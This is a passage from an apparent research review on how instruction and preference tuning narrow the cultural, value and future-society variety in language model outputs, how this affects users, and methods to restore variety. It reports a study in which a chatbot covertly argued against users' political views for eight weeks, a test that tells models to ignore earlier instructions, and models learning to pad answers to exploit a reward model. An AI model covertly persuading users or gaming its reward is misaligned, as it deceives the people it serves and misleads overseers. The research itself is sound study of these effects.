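A model can also depict societies as different but understate how much they differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society.

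The models' estimates varied across societies only 43 to 49 per cent as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviours.

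The compression could arise without any training towards sameness, because someone who knows little about how societies differ should guess close to the average. With correlations of 0.23 to 0.33, the estimates with the smallest squared error would show only about 23 to 33 per cent of the real variation, which is less than the models showed. Exaggerating the differences would therefore make the estimates worse unless the models also learned which societies differ and how. Eriksson and colleagues could not determine whether the models lacked this knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out, and they had no base models for comparison.

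In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, prompts in local languages removed between 22 and 69 per cent of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. A model that showed 47 per cent of the real variation would then show between 59 and 84 per cent. But in a smaller test that crossed four societies with four languages, the added differences matched the survey better for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

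When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Those ratings were closer to the models' estimates for the United States than to Americans' survey answers, which they did not match especially closely. About 70 per cent of the survey's respondents were students, which is a weakness, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy.

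Training a model on cultural data can further reduce the differences between its answers for different countries. In *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), six instruction-tuned models played people from 14 countries and answered 31 questions from the World Values Survey. On a diversity scale where 0 means people from different countries always give the same answer, real respondents scored 37.9 and the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2. The researchers then tuned the models on the answers of 20 respondents per country. Every model's answers became closer to those of real people, but every diversity score fell below 11, and one version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5.

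Both changes can have the same cause. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people answer yes to a question and 40 per cent answer no. A model that reproduces this split will match a randomly chosen person 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always outputs yes will match 60 per cent of the time. A model therefore scores higher on matching individuals if it drops the minority's answer. Skobelev and colleagues also trained models on survey answers and found that variety moved towards the human level. However, they measured the spread of answers within a group, so the two results may be compatible.

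### The variety of arguments for a value

The best evidence against a general loss of variety comes from *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025). The base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote sets of 5, 10 or 20 arguments about everyday dilemmas and public controversies. GPT-4o labelled each argument with the values it expressed, from a list of 301. For each value, the researchers pooled the arguments that expressed it and measured how much a file-compression program could shrink them. Repetitive text shrinks more, so greater shrinkage indicates less variety.

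Tuning made little difference to the variety of the arguments. Variety barely changed for two models on the everyday dilemmas, and for most models it was about the same or slightly lower on public controversies. Nair and Wang point out that earlier studies had found much larger losses of variety among repeated answers to the same question.

Both results can be true. Pooling arguments from more than a thousand dilemmas keeps the text varied, because an argument for honesty with a sick friend will use different words from one for honesty about a debt. A model could therefore score well even if it gave the same argument every time it was given a particular dilemma. The prompt also asked for different arguments, and the compression program detects repeated wording more easily than repeated ideas. The study is good evidence that tuned models can still apply a value to many situations, but it provides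 little evidence about whether a hundred people who ask the same question will get different arguments.

Nair and Wang also found that a model's choices in short answers poorly predicted the values it put first in longer ones. Tuning improved the agreement only modestly. A model that prefers independence in a multiple-choice test, for example, may not emphasise it in an essay about 2050. When a model does present a value it ranks low, it may also argue against that value. In one answer, Qwen2 made the case for avoiding conflict with a friend and then warned that doing so could erode respect and trust.

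### Favouring, omitting and being unable to voice

The claim that tuning narrows a model's values may mean that the model's answers favour some values, that they express fewer values, or that the model can no longer produce text that expresses certain values. These claims need different evidence, because a model could put personal freedom first in every answer but still mention ten other values and write a convincing defence of obedience on request.

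The best supported of the three claims is that models favour some values. Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both changed the training data and found that the models' positions changed with it. The invented professionals and the American default also reflect such preferences, but those studies did not establish that tuning caused them. Tuning also affects models differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made Llama, and to a lesser degree Qwen, more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow the norms more closely. Some preferences may also predate tuning. In *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025), models read stories in which two duties clash, such as a researcher's deadline and a child's fever, and chose which role should come first. They generally favoured family and work roles, even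 when the other duty was more urgent. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 2 were about as poor at prioritising the more urgent duty as the tuned versions.

The comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints is the most direct evidence on whether models show fewer values after tuning, but it measured how alike the answers were and did not count the values in them. The similar societies in the studies by Eriksson and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues are also relevant, but neither compares a base model with its preference-tuned version. Nair and Wang's results are evidence against a broad loss of arguments, but not against repetition.

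The experiments of Dierking and colleagues are the main evidence for the claim that models can no longer voice other values, though even their one-sided models could often still argue for the other side in free text. Liu and colleagues found a similar resistance in a different test, which told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing party's answer. Models that had stayed neutral through two stages of training switched 58 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for those that had leaned Democratic throughout and 2 per cent for those that had leaned Republican. Some of that resistance is useful, since attackers also tell models to ignore earlier instructions.

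Evidence from ordinary models is thinner. Dierking and colleagues cite *Spectrum Tuning*, in which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across many tasks. This is much weaker than showing that the tuned models cannot express a view. To test the claim for 2050, researchers could ask successive checkpoints to describe the society that a devout farming community hopes for, and have members of such communities judge whether they recognise it.

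## Studies of people who use these models

A model that gives a narrow range of answers does not necessarily narrow its users' ideas. Someone who reads a model's description of a prosperous city in 2050 might ignore it, argue with it, or add it to the futures they already had in mind. In several experiments on stories, essays and inventions, researchers have compared people who used a model with people who didn't. But the research on people imagining futures consists mostly of workshops with no comparison group.

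### More ideas each, less variety between them

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, recruited 36 people and analysed the ideas of 33. Each person spent eight minutes on each of four tasks. In two tasks they suggested improvements to a toy or a jigsaw puzzle, and in the other two they suggested what would happen after an impossible event, such as gravity becoming so weak that objects float away. They used ChatGPT 3.5 for half the tasks, and for the other half they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with hints such as "Turn it upside down".

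The participants produced 1,271 ideas. They had more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, in more categories and in greater detail. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, but the ideas on each person's list were not. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives similar ideas to different users, rather than making each user fixate on one idea.

Suppose ten people each imagine a different society in 2050, so the effective number is 10. A chatbot then suggests the same three other societies to all of them, and everyone adds these to their own. Each person now has four societies in mind instead of one, and the group has 13 instead of 10. But the three suggestions make up three quarters of the entries on the ten lists, and the effective number falls to about 7. If people replace their own ideas with the suggestions, it falls to 3.

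The cards give hints rather than ideas, and they may push people in different directions. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT users had more similar ideas than card users, but it doesn't show how either group compares with people who had no help.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) compared stories by people with and without access to ideas from GPT-4. In the study, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers. Of these, 95 wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those with the option used it. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to GPT-4.

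| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

"Usefulness" here means that a story suits its audience and could become a book. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. The rise in similarity is small in absolute terms, but it equals about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. Writers with access to GPT-4 also produced stories about 5 per cent closer to its suggestions, which suggests that they stayed near their starting point. Some of the similarity may come from GPT-4's wording.

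Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better story by asking a model for help, but no single writer can see that the stories have become more alike.

Neither experiment tests whether tuning matters, since both used only tuned models. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays with a base model, with InstructGPT, or alone. Anderson and colleagues report that the essays became more alike, in wording and in content, only with InstructGPT. This is the most direct evidence that tuning can affect what a group of people writes. But InstructGPT had gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Writers may also have ignored more of the base model's suggestions because they were less usable, in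 which case the variety of those suggestions was not what kept the essays different.

### Who has the first idea

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most experiments of this kind, the person remains in charge and the model makes suggestions. Hosanagar and Ahn varied who was in charge in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026). They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working. In the first, ChatGPT did everything from the idea to the editing, and the student could only accept or reject the result. In the second, the student supplied the idea and the outline, and ChatGPT drafted and edited. In the third, the student and ChatGPT worked together throughout.

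| Who supplied the idea and outline | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student, without AI (first day) | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student, with ChatGPT drafting | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and ChatGPT together | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| ChatGPT | 0.779 | 0.592 |

Stories were most alike when ChatGPT supplied the ideas. When students supplied the ideas and ChatGPT only wrote them up, the stories were still more alike than on the first day, but their genres were as varied as before. Much of the remaining similarity may therefore be in prose style. Genre is a crude measure, though, because a classifier with nine categories would put many different plots under science fiction.

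The comparison with the first day is weaker than the others because every student wrote alone first, and students who had already used their best personal story might have turned to stock plots on the second day even without ChatGPT. The comparison between the three ways of working doesn't have this problem. It also complicates the idea of a social dilemma, because students did not benefit from letting ChatGPT lead either. The change in rated quality from the stories they had written alone was 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale when ChatGPT led than when they worked together throughout.

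*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with metaphors. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from a model, or with a model polishing their own ideas. The model's ideas made the metaphors less varied as a collection, but its polishing preserved their variety. Without AI, the non-native speakers contributed more variety than the native speakers, but this difference was undetectable when the model supplied ideas. People who bring something unusual to a group may therefore see their contribution shrink the most when they use a model's ideas.

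This is probably because the suggestions themselves vary little. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of product ideas, and in all five the models' ideas were less varied than people's.

### Workshops on the future

*Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops on future cities at a science museum in Japan in September 2025. The 31 participants worked in eight groups, two of which consisted mainly of schoolchildren. Each group chose a setting, such as a station or a park, and discussed what it might be like with digital signs. A facilitator turned the discussion into a prompt, an image generator drew the scene, and the group discussed the picture. Each group repeated this two to four times in half an hour.

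Over the rounds, the groups talked more about what a picture can show, such as street layouts, the shape and position of displays, and the look of the city. They talked less about what the signs were for, when people would use them and what infrastructure they would need. One group began by discussing tourist information, congestion and a relaxing public space. After seeing the first picture based on its ideas, it discussed whether the scene looked relaxing and how the displays would affect views and shade. Other groups raised surveillance, mistaken identification and emergency power, but seldom discussed them for long.

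Topics dropped out of the discussions without anyone deciding to drop them. In one group, several people wanted to use the signs in disasters, and the facilitator added missing persons and relief supplies to the prompt. The picture mostly showed roads, so the group went on to discuss lanes and road markings. A participant who asked where the park had gone made no further recorded contribution. In another group, one picture showed many kinds of vehicle moving at different speeds, but the next showed ordinary cars, and the group left the mix of vehicles out of its final presentation.

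People also got ideas from the pictures. One picture showed semi-transparent displays that nobody had requested, and a participant suggested that such displays could carry information without spoiling the view. A different group had proposed putting screens on bridges, roads and guardrails, but disliked the city in the resulting picture. "I would not want to go to a place like this," one member said. Another suggested getting rid of physical signs and showing each person only the information they wanted.

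Kubota and colleagues did not compare these groups with others that worked without pictures or with hand-drawn sketches, which also favour what is visible. The lead researcher formed the impression that the pictures narrowed the discussion while running the workshops, and then led the analysis, but deliberately searched for counterexamples. The study describes in detail how a group can stop discussing a possible future without noticing, but it cannot show that this happens more often with AI than without it.

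*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop on recycling with ten managers of a municipal company in the Swedish city of Borås. The managers had a chart of seven themes, such as energy supply and who is responsible for waste, with two or three possible developments for each, giving 288 combinations. Two groups each picked a combination, and ChatGPT turned their choices into a scenario for 2045.

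The two scenarios were similar in style, and they overlapped partly because both groups of managers had picked the same development for four of the seven themes. But ChatGPT also added judgments that were not in the prompts. One group had chosen public management of waste, which ChatGPT described as "more efficient and sustainable". The other had chosen private management, which ChatGPT described as causing a lack of coordination. Persson and colleagues report that ChatGPT presented some trends as good that some of the managers considered bad, and that this started a discussion. A person who reads such a scenario alone may not notice that its judgments are open to dispute.

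Six managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that the workshop had given them new perspectives and that they felt some ownership of the scenarios. Only half thought a scenario they had helped create captured the future best, so there was little sign that they had become attached to their own scenarios. The managers were new to this kind of exercise, and a workshop without ChatGPT might have helped them as much.

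The largest of these studies is *The Time Machine* (Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues, 2025), which tested a scenario generator built on GPT-4 in six trials with 222 participants. More than half of the generated scenarios included new ideas, which is good evidence that a model can give people ideas they hadn't thought of. To learn whether it narrows the range of futures across groups, researchers would also have to check whether different groups received the same new ideas.

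In *When happy accidents spark creativity*, Epstein, Schroeder and Newman (2022) asked people at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to write down utopian visions, then used an early image generator to illustrate them. Ten participants later looked at the pictures of their visions. Four found new ways to carry out the vision, and four made unexpected connections. One participant had asked for public views of the ocean and got people on a beach with no ocean, which prompted thoughts about relationships between people. Epstein and colleagues attribute such insights to the mismatch between request and picture, and warn that more realistic generators might remove it. If they are right, a model that reliably produces the picture most people like could be less useful for imagining futures than one that does so less reliably.

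### Aspirational affordance and harm

The experiments and workshops deal with what people produce in an hour or two. Fazelpour and Magnani, whose pictures of Iranian schoolgirls in 2040 showed new gadgets and old rules, are concerned with what people come to hope for. They start from the psychological term "affordance", a possibility for action that something offers to someone. A flight of stairs affords climbing to most people but not to a wheelchair user. An aspirational affordance is the way in which shared concepts, images and stories help or hinder people in imagining what they and their society could become. The argument runs roughly as follows:

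1. People use the concepts, images and stories around them to imagine how things could be.
2. They consider only a few of the many possibilities, and what they have seen affects which ones come to mind and seem attainable.
3. Generative models supply a growing share of what people see.
4. Models leave out or distort possibilities that matter to some people.
5. Those people therefore find it harder to imagine other futures, other selves, or ways of getting there.

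Fazelpour and Magnani call the result in step 5 an aspirational harm. They imagine a careers adviser that shows girls many women scientists, all of whom succeeded by being resilient in a male-dominated workplace. The portrayal is respectful, but a girl who wants a different kind of career sees no example of one.

The first two steps have the most research behind them. Fazelpour and Magnani cite psychological work from the 1970s onwards, including evidence that people think a possibility is more likely when it comes to mind easily. The finding that writers stay close to GPT-4's suggestions also fits this.

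For step 3, they give three reasons why models might have more influence than books or films. Conversations with a chatbot are personal and private, so nobody else is there to object to a one-sided picture. Designers, advertisers and film-makers also use models, so people see the output without knowing where it came from. And a few companies control most of the systems, so one model's quirk can reach everyone, while an odd ideal in one magazine would be countered by other magazines. Different companies' models are also similar, which strengthens this last point. But none of the three reasons shows how often people see futures generated by models.

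Studies of the futures that models depict give step 4 some support. Step 5 matters most and has the least evidence. The writing experiments measured what people wrote while using a model, not what they could imagine a month later without one. Fazelpour and Magnani don't claim that the effect is automatic. A person has to notice a possibility and have reasons and means to pursue it, so the same picture can affect two people differently.

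*The Politics of Homogeneity* (Peter, 2026) extends the argument from individuals to whole societies. Peter argues that models are alike because of design choices that project particular worldviews onto users everywhere, whatever the designers intended. Models then direct collective attention and investment towards a few "futures worth building" and discard the alternatives as noise. Peter draws on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who argued that dominant groups rule partly by consent, and concludes that one set of futures comes to look like common sense.

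This argument is theoretical, and only its starting point, the similarity of models' answers, is supported by data. Researchers could test the claim about investment by checking whether cities or firms that plan with chatbots end up funding a smaller range of projects than those that don't. That finding would be more useful than further evidence of similar answers, because it would show an effect outside the conversation.

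### Choice, other media and a wider range

Users can choose, edit and resist what a model suggests, and some do, as when the Japanese group rejected its own city of screens. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a program that helps people write about a future in which a policy risk affects them personally, and lets them accept, reject or change each suggestion. But the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were also free to ignore GPT-4, and their stories still became more alike. People also can't reject what they don't see, and the disaster plans in the Japanese workshop disappeared without anyone rejecting them. Anderson and colleagues think that users could resist better if they knew what a model tends to suggest to everyone else.

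Another reply is that films, advertisements and newspapers also supply clichéd visions of the future. This is hard to assess, because the experiments compared using a model with having no help or using a deck of cards. A fairer test would give some people a model's descriptions of 2050, others films and articles about the future, and the rest nothing, and compare the range of societies each group can imagine. If the first two groups did equally badly, the models would be no worse than the media they replace.

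The best-supported reply is that a model can widen one person's range of ideas. People had more kinds of ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and most people Epstein and colleagues interviewed gained new ideas from a picture. Persson and colleagues suggest that for people new to thinking about the future, it may be enough for a scenario to stretch their own assumptions. A town planning its waste collection could benefit even if a hundred other towns get the same scenarios. Only someone who compared the towns' plans would notice the lost variety, which would matter most if all the plans rested on the same mistaken assumption.

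### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Many of the worries assume that small influences add up. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes a loop in which models favour common patterns, users absorb them, and the patterns become more common still. It cites evidence that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. This could be because people now write more alike or because models wrote or edited more of the text, and neither would show that people think more alike.

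Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested gradual persuasion directly. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against each participant's opinion on universal basic income in one group, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified version, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

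Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people whom the covert arguments did reach, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect, which suggests that a passing remark has much less effect than a long discussion.

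This is a good reason not to assume that years of everyday chatbot use will change what people hope for. If a chatbot set up to change people's minds has so little effect in eight weeks, one that only mentions the same few futures in passing may have even less. However, a person who asks for a description of 2050 gets several hundred words on that subject, which is closer to the open conversation than to a passing mention.

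Velez and colleagues also measured opinions about a policy that participants were asked about every week, but the worry about narrow futures is about options that people never hear of. A participant could finish the eight weeks with the same opinion of basic income and still not have come across any other way to share the wealth of an automated economy.

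## Trials of methods that keep variety and alignment together

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but a high enough temperature turns them into nonsense. It is harder to get more kinds of future while keeping the correct facts, safe behaviour and relevant answers that tuning is meant to provide. Researchers have tried to do this by changing how they prompt a finished model and by changing how they train it.

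### What a remedy must keep

The companies' published rules show what they would be least willing to give up. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document describing how its Claude models should behave, ranks good values and avoiding harmful actions above helpfulness when they conflict. The full document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), also lists things Claude must always refuse to do, such as helping to make biological weapons. The commentary *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* says that the document otherwise mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values and asks Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed".

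OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says its models should follow the Spec together with instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because the company values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules of an earlier version, under which models should assume an objective point of view and "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".

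Under these passages, a model should treat views fairly and be willing to express any of them. A model could comply with all of them and still describe the same solar-powered city to a thousand users, provided it described the city fairly and switched to another society on request. The passages therefore address bias and steerability more than how varied a model's default answers are.

Some answers, such as forecasts and refusals, should be the same every time. A model that refuses to help with a weapon only 95 times in 100 is unsafe. A good method therefore needs a way to add variety only where it is wanted, such as in stories and accounts of what could happen.

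### Changing the sampling or the request

Raising the temperature is the simplest change. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had small instruction-tuned models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. Higher temperatures lowered the stories' quality, as judged by another language model, and beyond a certain point added no variety. One reason is that temperature affects every token, so raising it makes the grammar more random along with the plot.

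Min-p sampling is meant to limit that damage. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is a tenth and the most likely token has a probability of 60 per cent, it keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 6 per cent. When many tokens are about equally likely, it keeps most of them. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p on their open-ended requests and still found that 81 per cent of the pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.7. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

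Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other changes made when a model is prompted. They also doubt that min-p increases variety. When they reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's inventors had collected, they found that it had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between the two.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of the request "Write a metaphor about" a topic. One asked for a creative metaphor, another told the model it was a poet known for startling images, and a third told it to work out what most language models would write and do something else. Fifteen models answered each version 50 times for each of twelve topics. The rewordings produced more variety than the plain request in 79.6 to 91.7 per cent of 108 comparisons, depending on the rewording. The comparisons covered the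 topics, three measures, and variety both within and across models.

It was less clear whether rewording increased the variety of ideas. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that the language model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors. If rewording had the same effect on requests about 2050, the prosperous city would become less dominant, but the answers would not necessarily depict any new societies.

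A user can also ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, verbalized sampling, as a remedy for typicality bias. The model lists several answers with a probability for each, and the software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The idea is that a model asked for one society gives the most typical one, but even a typical list has to contain several. A person who reads the whole list also sees the alternatives, unlike someone who receives a single answer from software that varies its answers across users. But tuned models tend to be overconfident when they state probabilities, so readers should not treat the listed probabilities as forecasts.

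Springer and colleagues tested a similar method without the probabilities. They asked instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write several stories in one conversation and to make them different from each other. The stories became more varied but were still much less varied than the base models' stories. Having the models brainstorm first did not close the gap either.

This supports the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues drew from the Olmo 3 checkpoints, that changes made when a model is queried cannot restore lost variety on their own. Their own evidence is limited because it comes from only one such change, switching off a model's reasoning. A prompt can bring out a society that the model still describes occasionally. But if tuning has reduced that society to one answer in ten thousand, a request for something unusual will probably produce a standard unusual answer instead, like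 the durian in Parikh's census.

A large practical advantage of prompts is that anyone can change them today. Companies can also add hidden instructions that ask for variety, so users get more varied answers without asking.

### Rewarding answers that are both rare and good

Ordinary preference tuning doesn't reward an answer for being different from others. Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) changes this by building each DPO pair from several answers to one request, with a rare, high-quality answer as the preferred one and a common, low-quality answer as the rejected one. Another method, DARLING, uses reinforcement learning and multiplies an answer's quality score by its diversity score, so an answer must score well on both to earn a high reward.

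*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares these methods with a new one called MoDA, for "mode-conditioned diversity alignment". MoDA gives one model six numbered roles through instructions as plain as "You are role 1". Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model answers the same request once in each role.
2. A reward model scores the quality of the six answers.
3. An answer that meets a minimum quality earns a bonus, which is larger the further the answer is from the most similar of the other five. The minimum depends on how well the original model answered that request.
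4. Answers lose points for being too long, switching language or mentioning the role.
5. Training makes the answers with the highest totals more likely.

The roles have no content at the start, and the model learns different habits for each because copying another role earns no bonus. After training, a user can leave out the role to get one reliable answer or ask in several roles to get alternatives. In a hundred answers to "Name a shade of blue", the small model Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before this training and 40 after.

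The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B that answered without reasoning first. Variety is the average embedding distance between answers to the same request. General accuracy is the average score on seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and similar skills. The last two columns come from a task in which the model reads earlier research and writes the title and abstract of a plausible future paper.

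| Training | Variety, open-ended requests | General accuracy | Variety, future papers | Quality, future papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None of these methods | 0.132 | 62.9% | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% | 0.233 | 3.96 |
| DARLING, original data | 0.185 | 62.7% | 0.192 | 4.03 |
| DARLING, MoDA's data | 0.203 | 57.9% | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% | 0.176 | 3.96 |

MoDA more than tripled variety on open-ended requests and raised accuracy on the general tests. On future papers, it increased variety only a little and slightly lowered quality. One version of DARLING made the papers far more varied but cut their quality by almost half. A method that adds variety on open-ended requests may therefore do little to widen the range of futures a model depicts.

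The gains in accuracy also call for caution. MoDA raised the school mathematics score of another small model, GLM-4-9B, from 22 to 85 per cent. Training on ten thousand general requests is very unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics, so it probably made the model's answers easier to score.

MoDA may sometimes produce too much variety. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA training raised the variety of its answers to open-ended requests from 0.136 to 0.909. Texts on unrelated subjects usually differ about this much, so some of the answers may no longer address the request. On another test of open-ended answers, the same training lowered quality from 4.90 to 3.39.

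The minimum quality requirement was essential, because without any reward for quality, the model's accuracy collapsed when it answered in roles. Even with the full reward, GLM-4-9B learned to add pointless introductions because the reward model scored long answers higher. Telling the original model to take numbered roles, without any training, increased variety much less than MoDA did.

### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

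Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss instead of reversing it. They divide an answer into what it is about and how the model writes it:

P(answer) = sum over subjects of P(subject) × P(answer | subject)

Instruction tuning is supposed to improve the second factor, since users want clear and helpful writing. But it also changes the first, because the model picks up the narrower range of subjects in the tuning examples. In these experiments, adding more examples made the stories less varied. Springer and colleagues therefore take the first factor from pretraining and only the second from tuning.

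One method adds short labels to the pretraining text, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "ACTION: departure". The model learns to write a label and then a passage that fits it. Instruction tuning uses labelled examples but trains the model only on the answers, so the way it chooses labels barely changes. When a user makes a request, the model writes a label, which the software can hide, and then a matching answer. For one story, it chose Baghdad as the location and wrote about a woman named Amira, while an ordinarily tuned model wrote about a girl named Alice in a tiny cottage.

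In the largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, the variety score for stories was 8.56 for an ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary instruction tuning and 8.30 with the labels. The labels prevented about 85 per cent of the loss. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same with labels (62.3 per cent) as without (62.4). In a further test, narrowing the range of characters in the tuning stories hardly narrowed the range in the labelled model's own stories.

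The method has to begin in pretraining. When Springer and colleagues introduced the labels only during instruction tuning, most of the benefit disappeared, so a developer could not easily use the method to repair a finished model. The models were also very small by current standards, and they had instruction tuning but not preference tuning. A reward model that scored cheerful stories higher could still train a labelled model to choose cheerful labels.

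### Setting the shares of four futures

The methods described so far increase variety without specifying which answers should become more common. Dierking and colleagues instead let a developer set a target share for each perspective, then look for the distribution that meets the target while lowering the ordinary RLHF objective as little as possible.

Suppose a model describes four kinds of society in 2050. After ordinary RLHF, 90 per cent of its answers describe a high-tech city, 7 per cent a reformed version of today's society, 2 per cent a network of self-governing villages and 1 per cent a surveillance state. The developer wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best solution gives each answer the probability

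new probability = RLHF probability × (new share of its kind / RLHF share of its kind)

The probability of every account of the city is multiplied by 40/90, or about 0.44, and that of every account of the surveillance state by 10. Suppose one especially good account made up 60 per cent of the surveillance-state answers. Its share stays the same after the change, so its overall probability rises from 0.6 to 6 per cent. The model describes the surveillance state more often but keeps the preferred ways of describing it.

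The proof uses the fact that any departure from the RLHF optimum lowers the objective by the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by β, the inverse temperature. Changing the relative probabilities of answers within a kind would add to that divergence without bringing the shares of each kind closer to the target, so the best solution leaves those relative probabilities unchanged. In this example the divergence is 0.80, so at a β of 10 the objective falls by 0.08. This is less than half the reward gap of 0.20 that corresponds to a 55-to-45 preference among raters.

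A developer can also ask the model to come close to the target without matching it exactly. A second theorem shows that each share is then proportional to

(RLHF share)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which matches it. For the four societies this gives:

| α | High-tech city | Reformed society | Villages | Surveillance state | Effective number |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
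| 0 | 90.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 71.4% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 46.6% | 27.8% | 17.1% | 8.5% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 3.6 |

#### From the theorem to training

In practice, training cannot adjust the probability of every possible answer, so Dierking and colleagues use an approximation called stance-distribution matching. One language model identifies requests that bear on the chosen question of value, and another rates each answer's position from 1 to 7. Training then rewards positions that have recently been too rare and penalises those that have been too common.

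They tried this twice on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with questions about everyday decisions. In one run, the reward favoured competition over care, while the target was a spread of views on how much say leaders should have. The model's preference for competition rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and its spread of views on leadership moved closer to the target, with the KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the reward and the target partly conflicted, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

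The method worked in part, but it preserved variety only in the attribute that had a target. A developer who set target shares for forms of government in 2050 but not for religion could still end up with a model that describes only secular societies.

The approximation also lets a model meet the target without varying its answers to any one request. To save on sampling, training compares the target with answers pooled from many different requests. A model could therefore always describe the city when asked about society in 2050 and always describe the villages when asked about work in 2050. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural, because people mainly need to see different perspectives across all their requests. But everyone who sends the same request could still get the same society. The theorems treat each request separately, so they do not cover the pooled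 version.

#### Training a model to recognise other views

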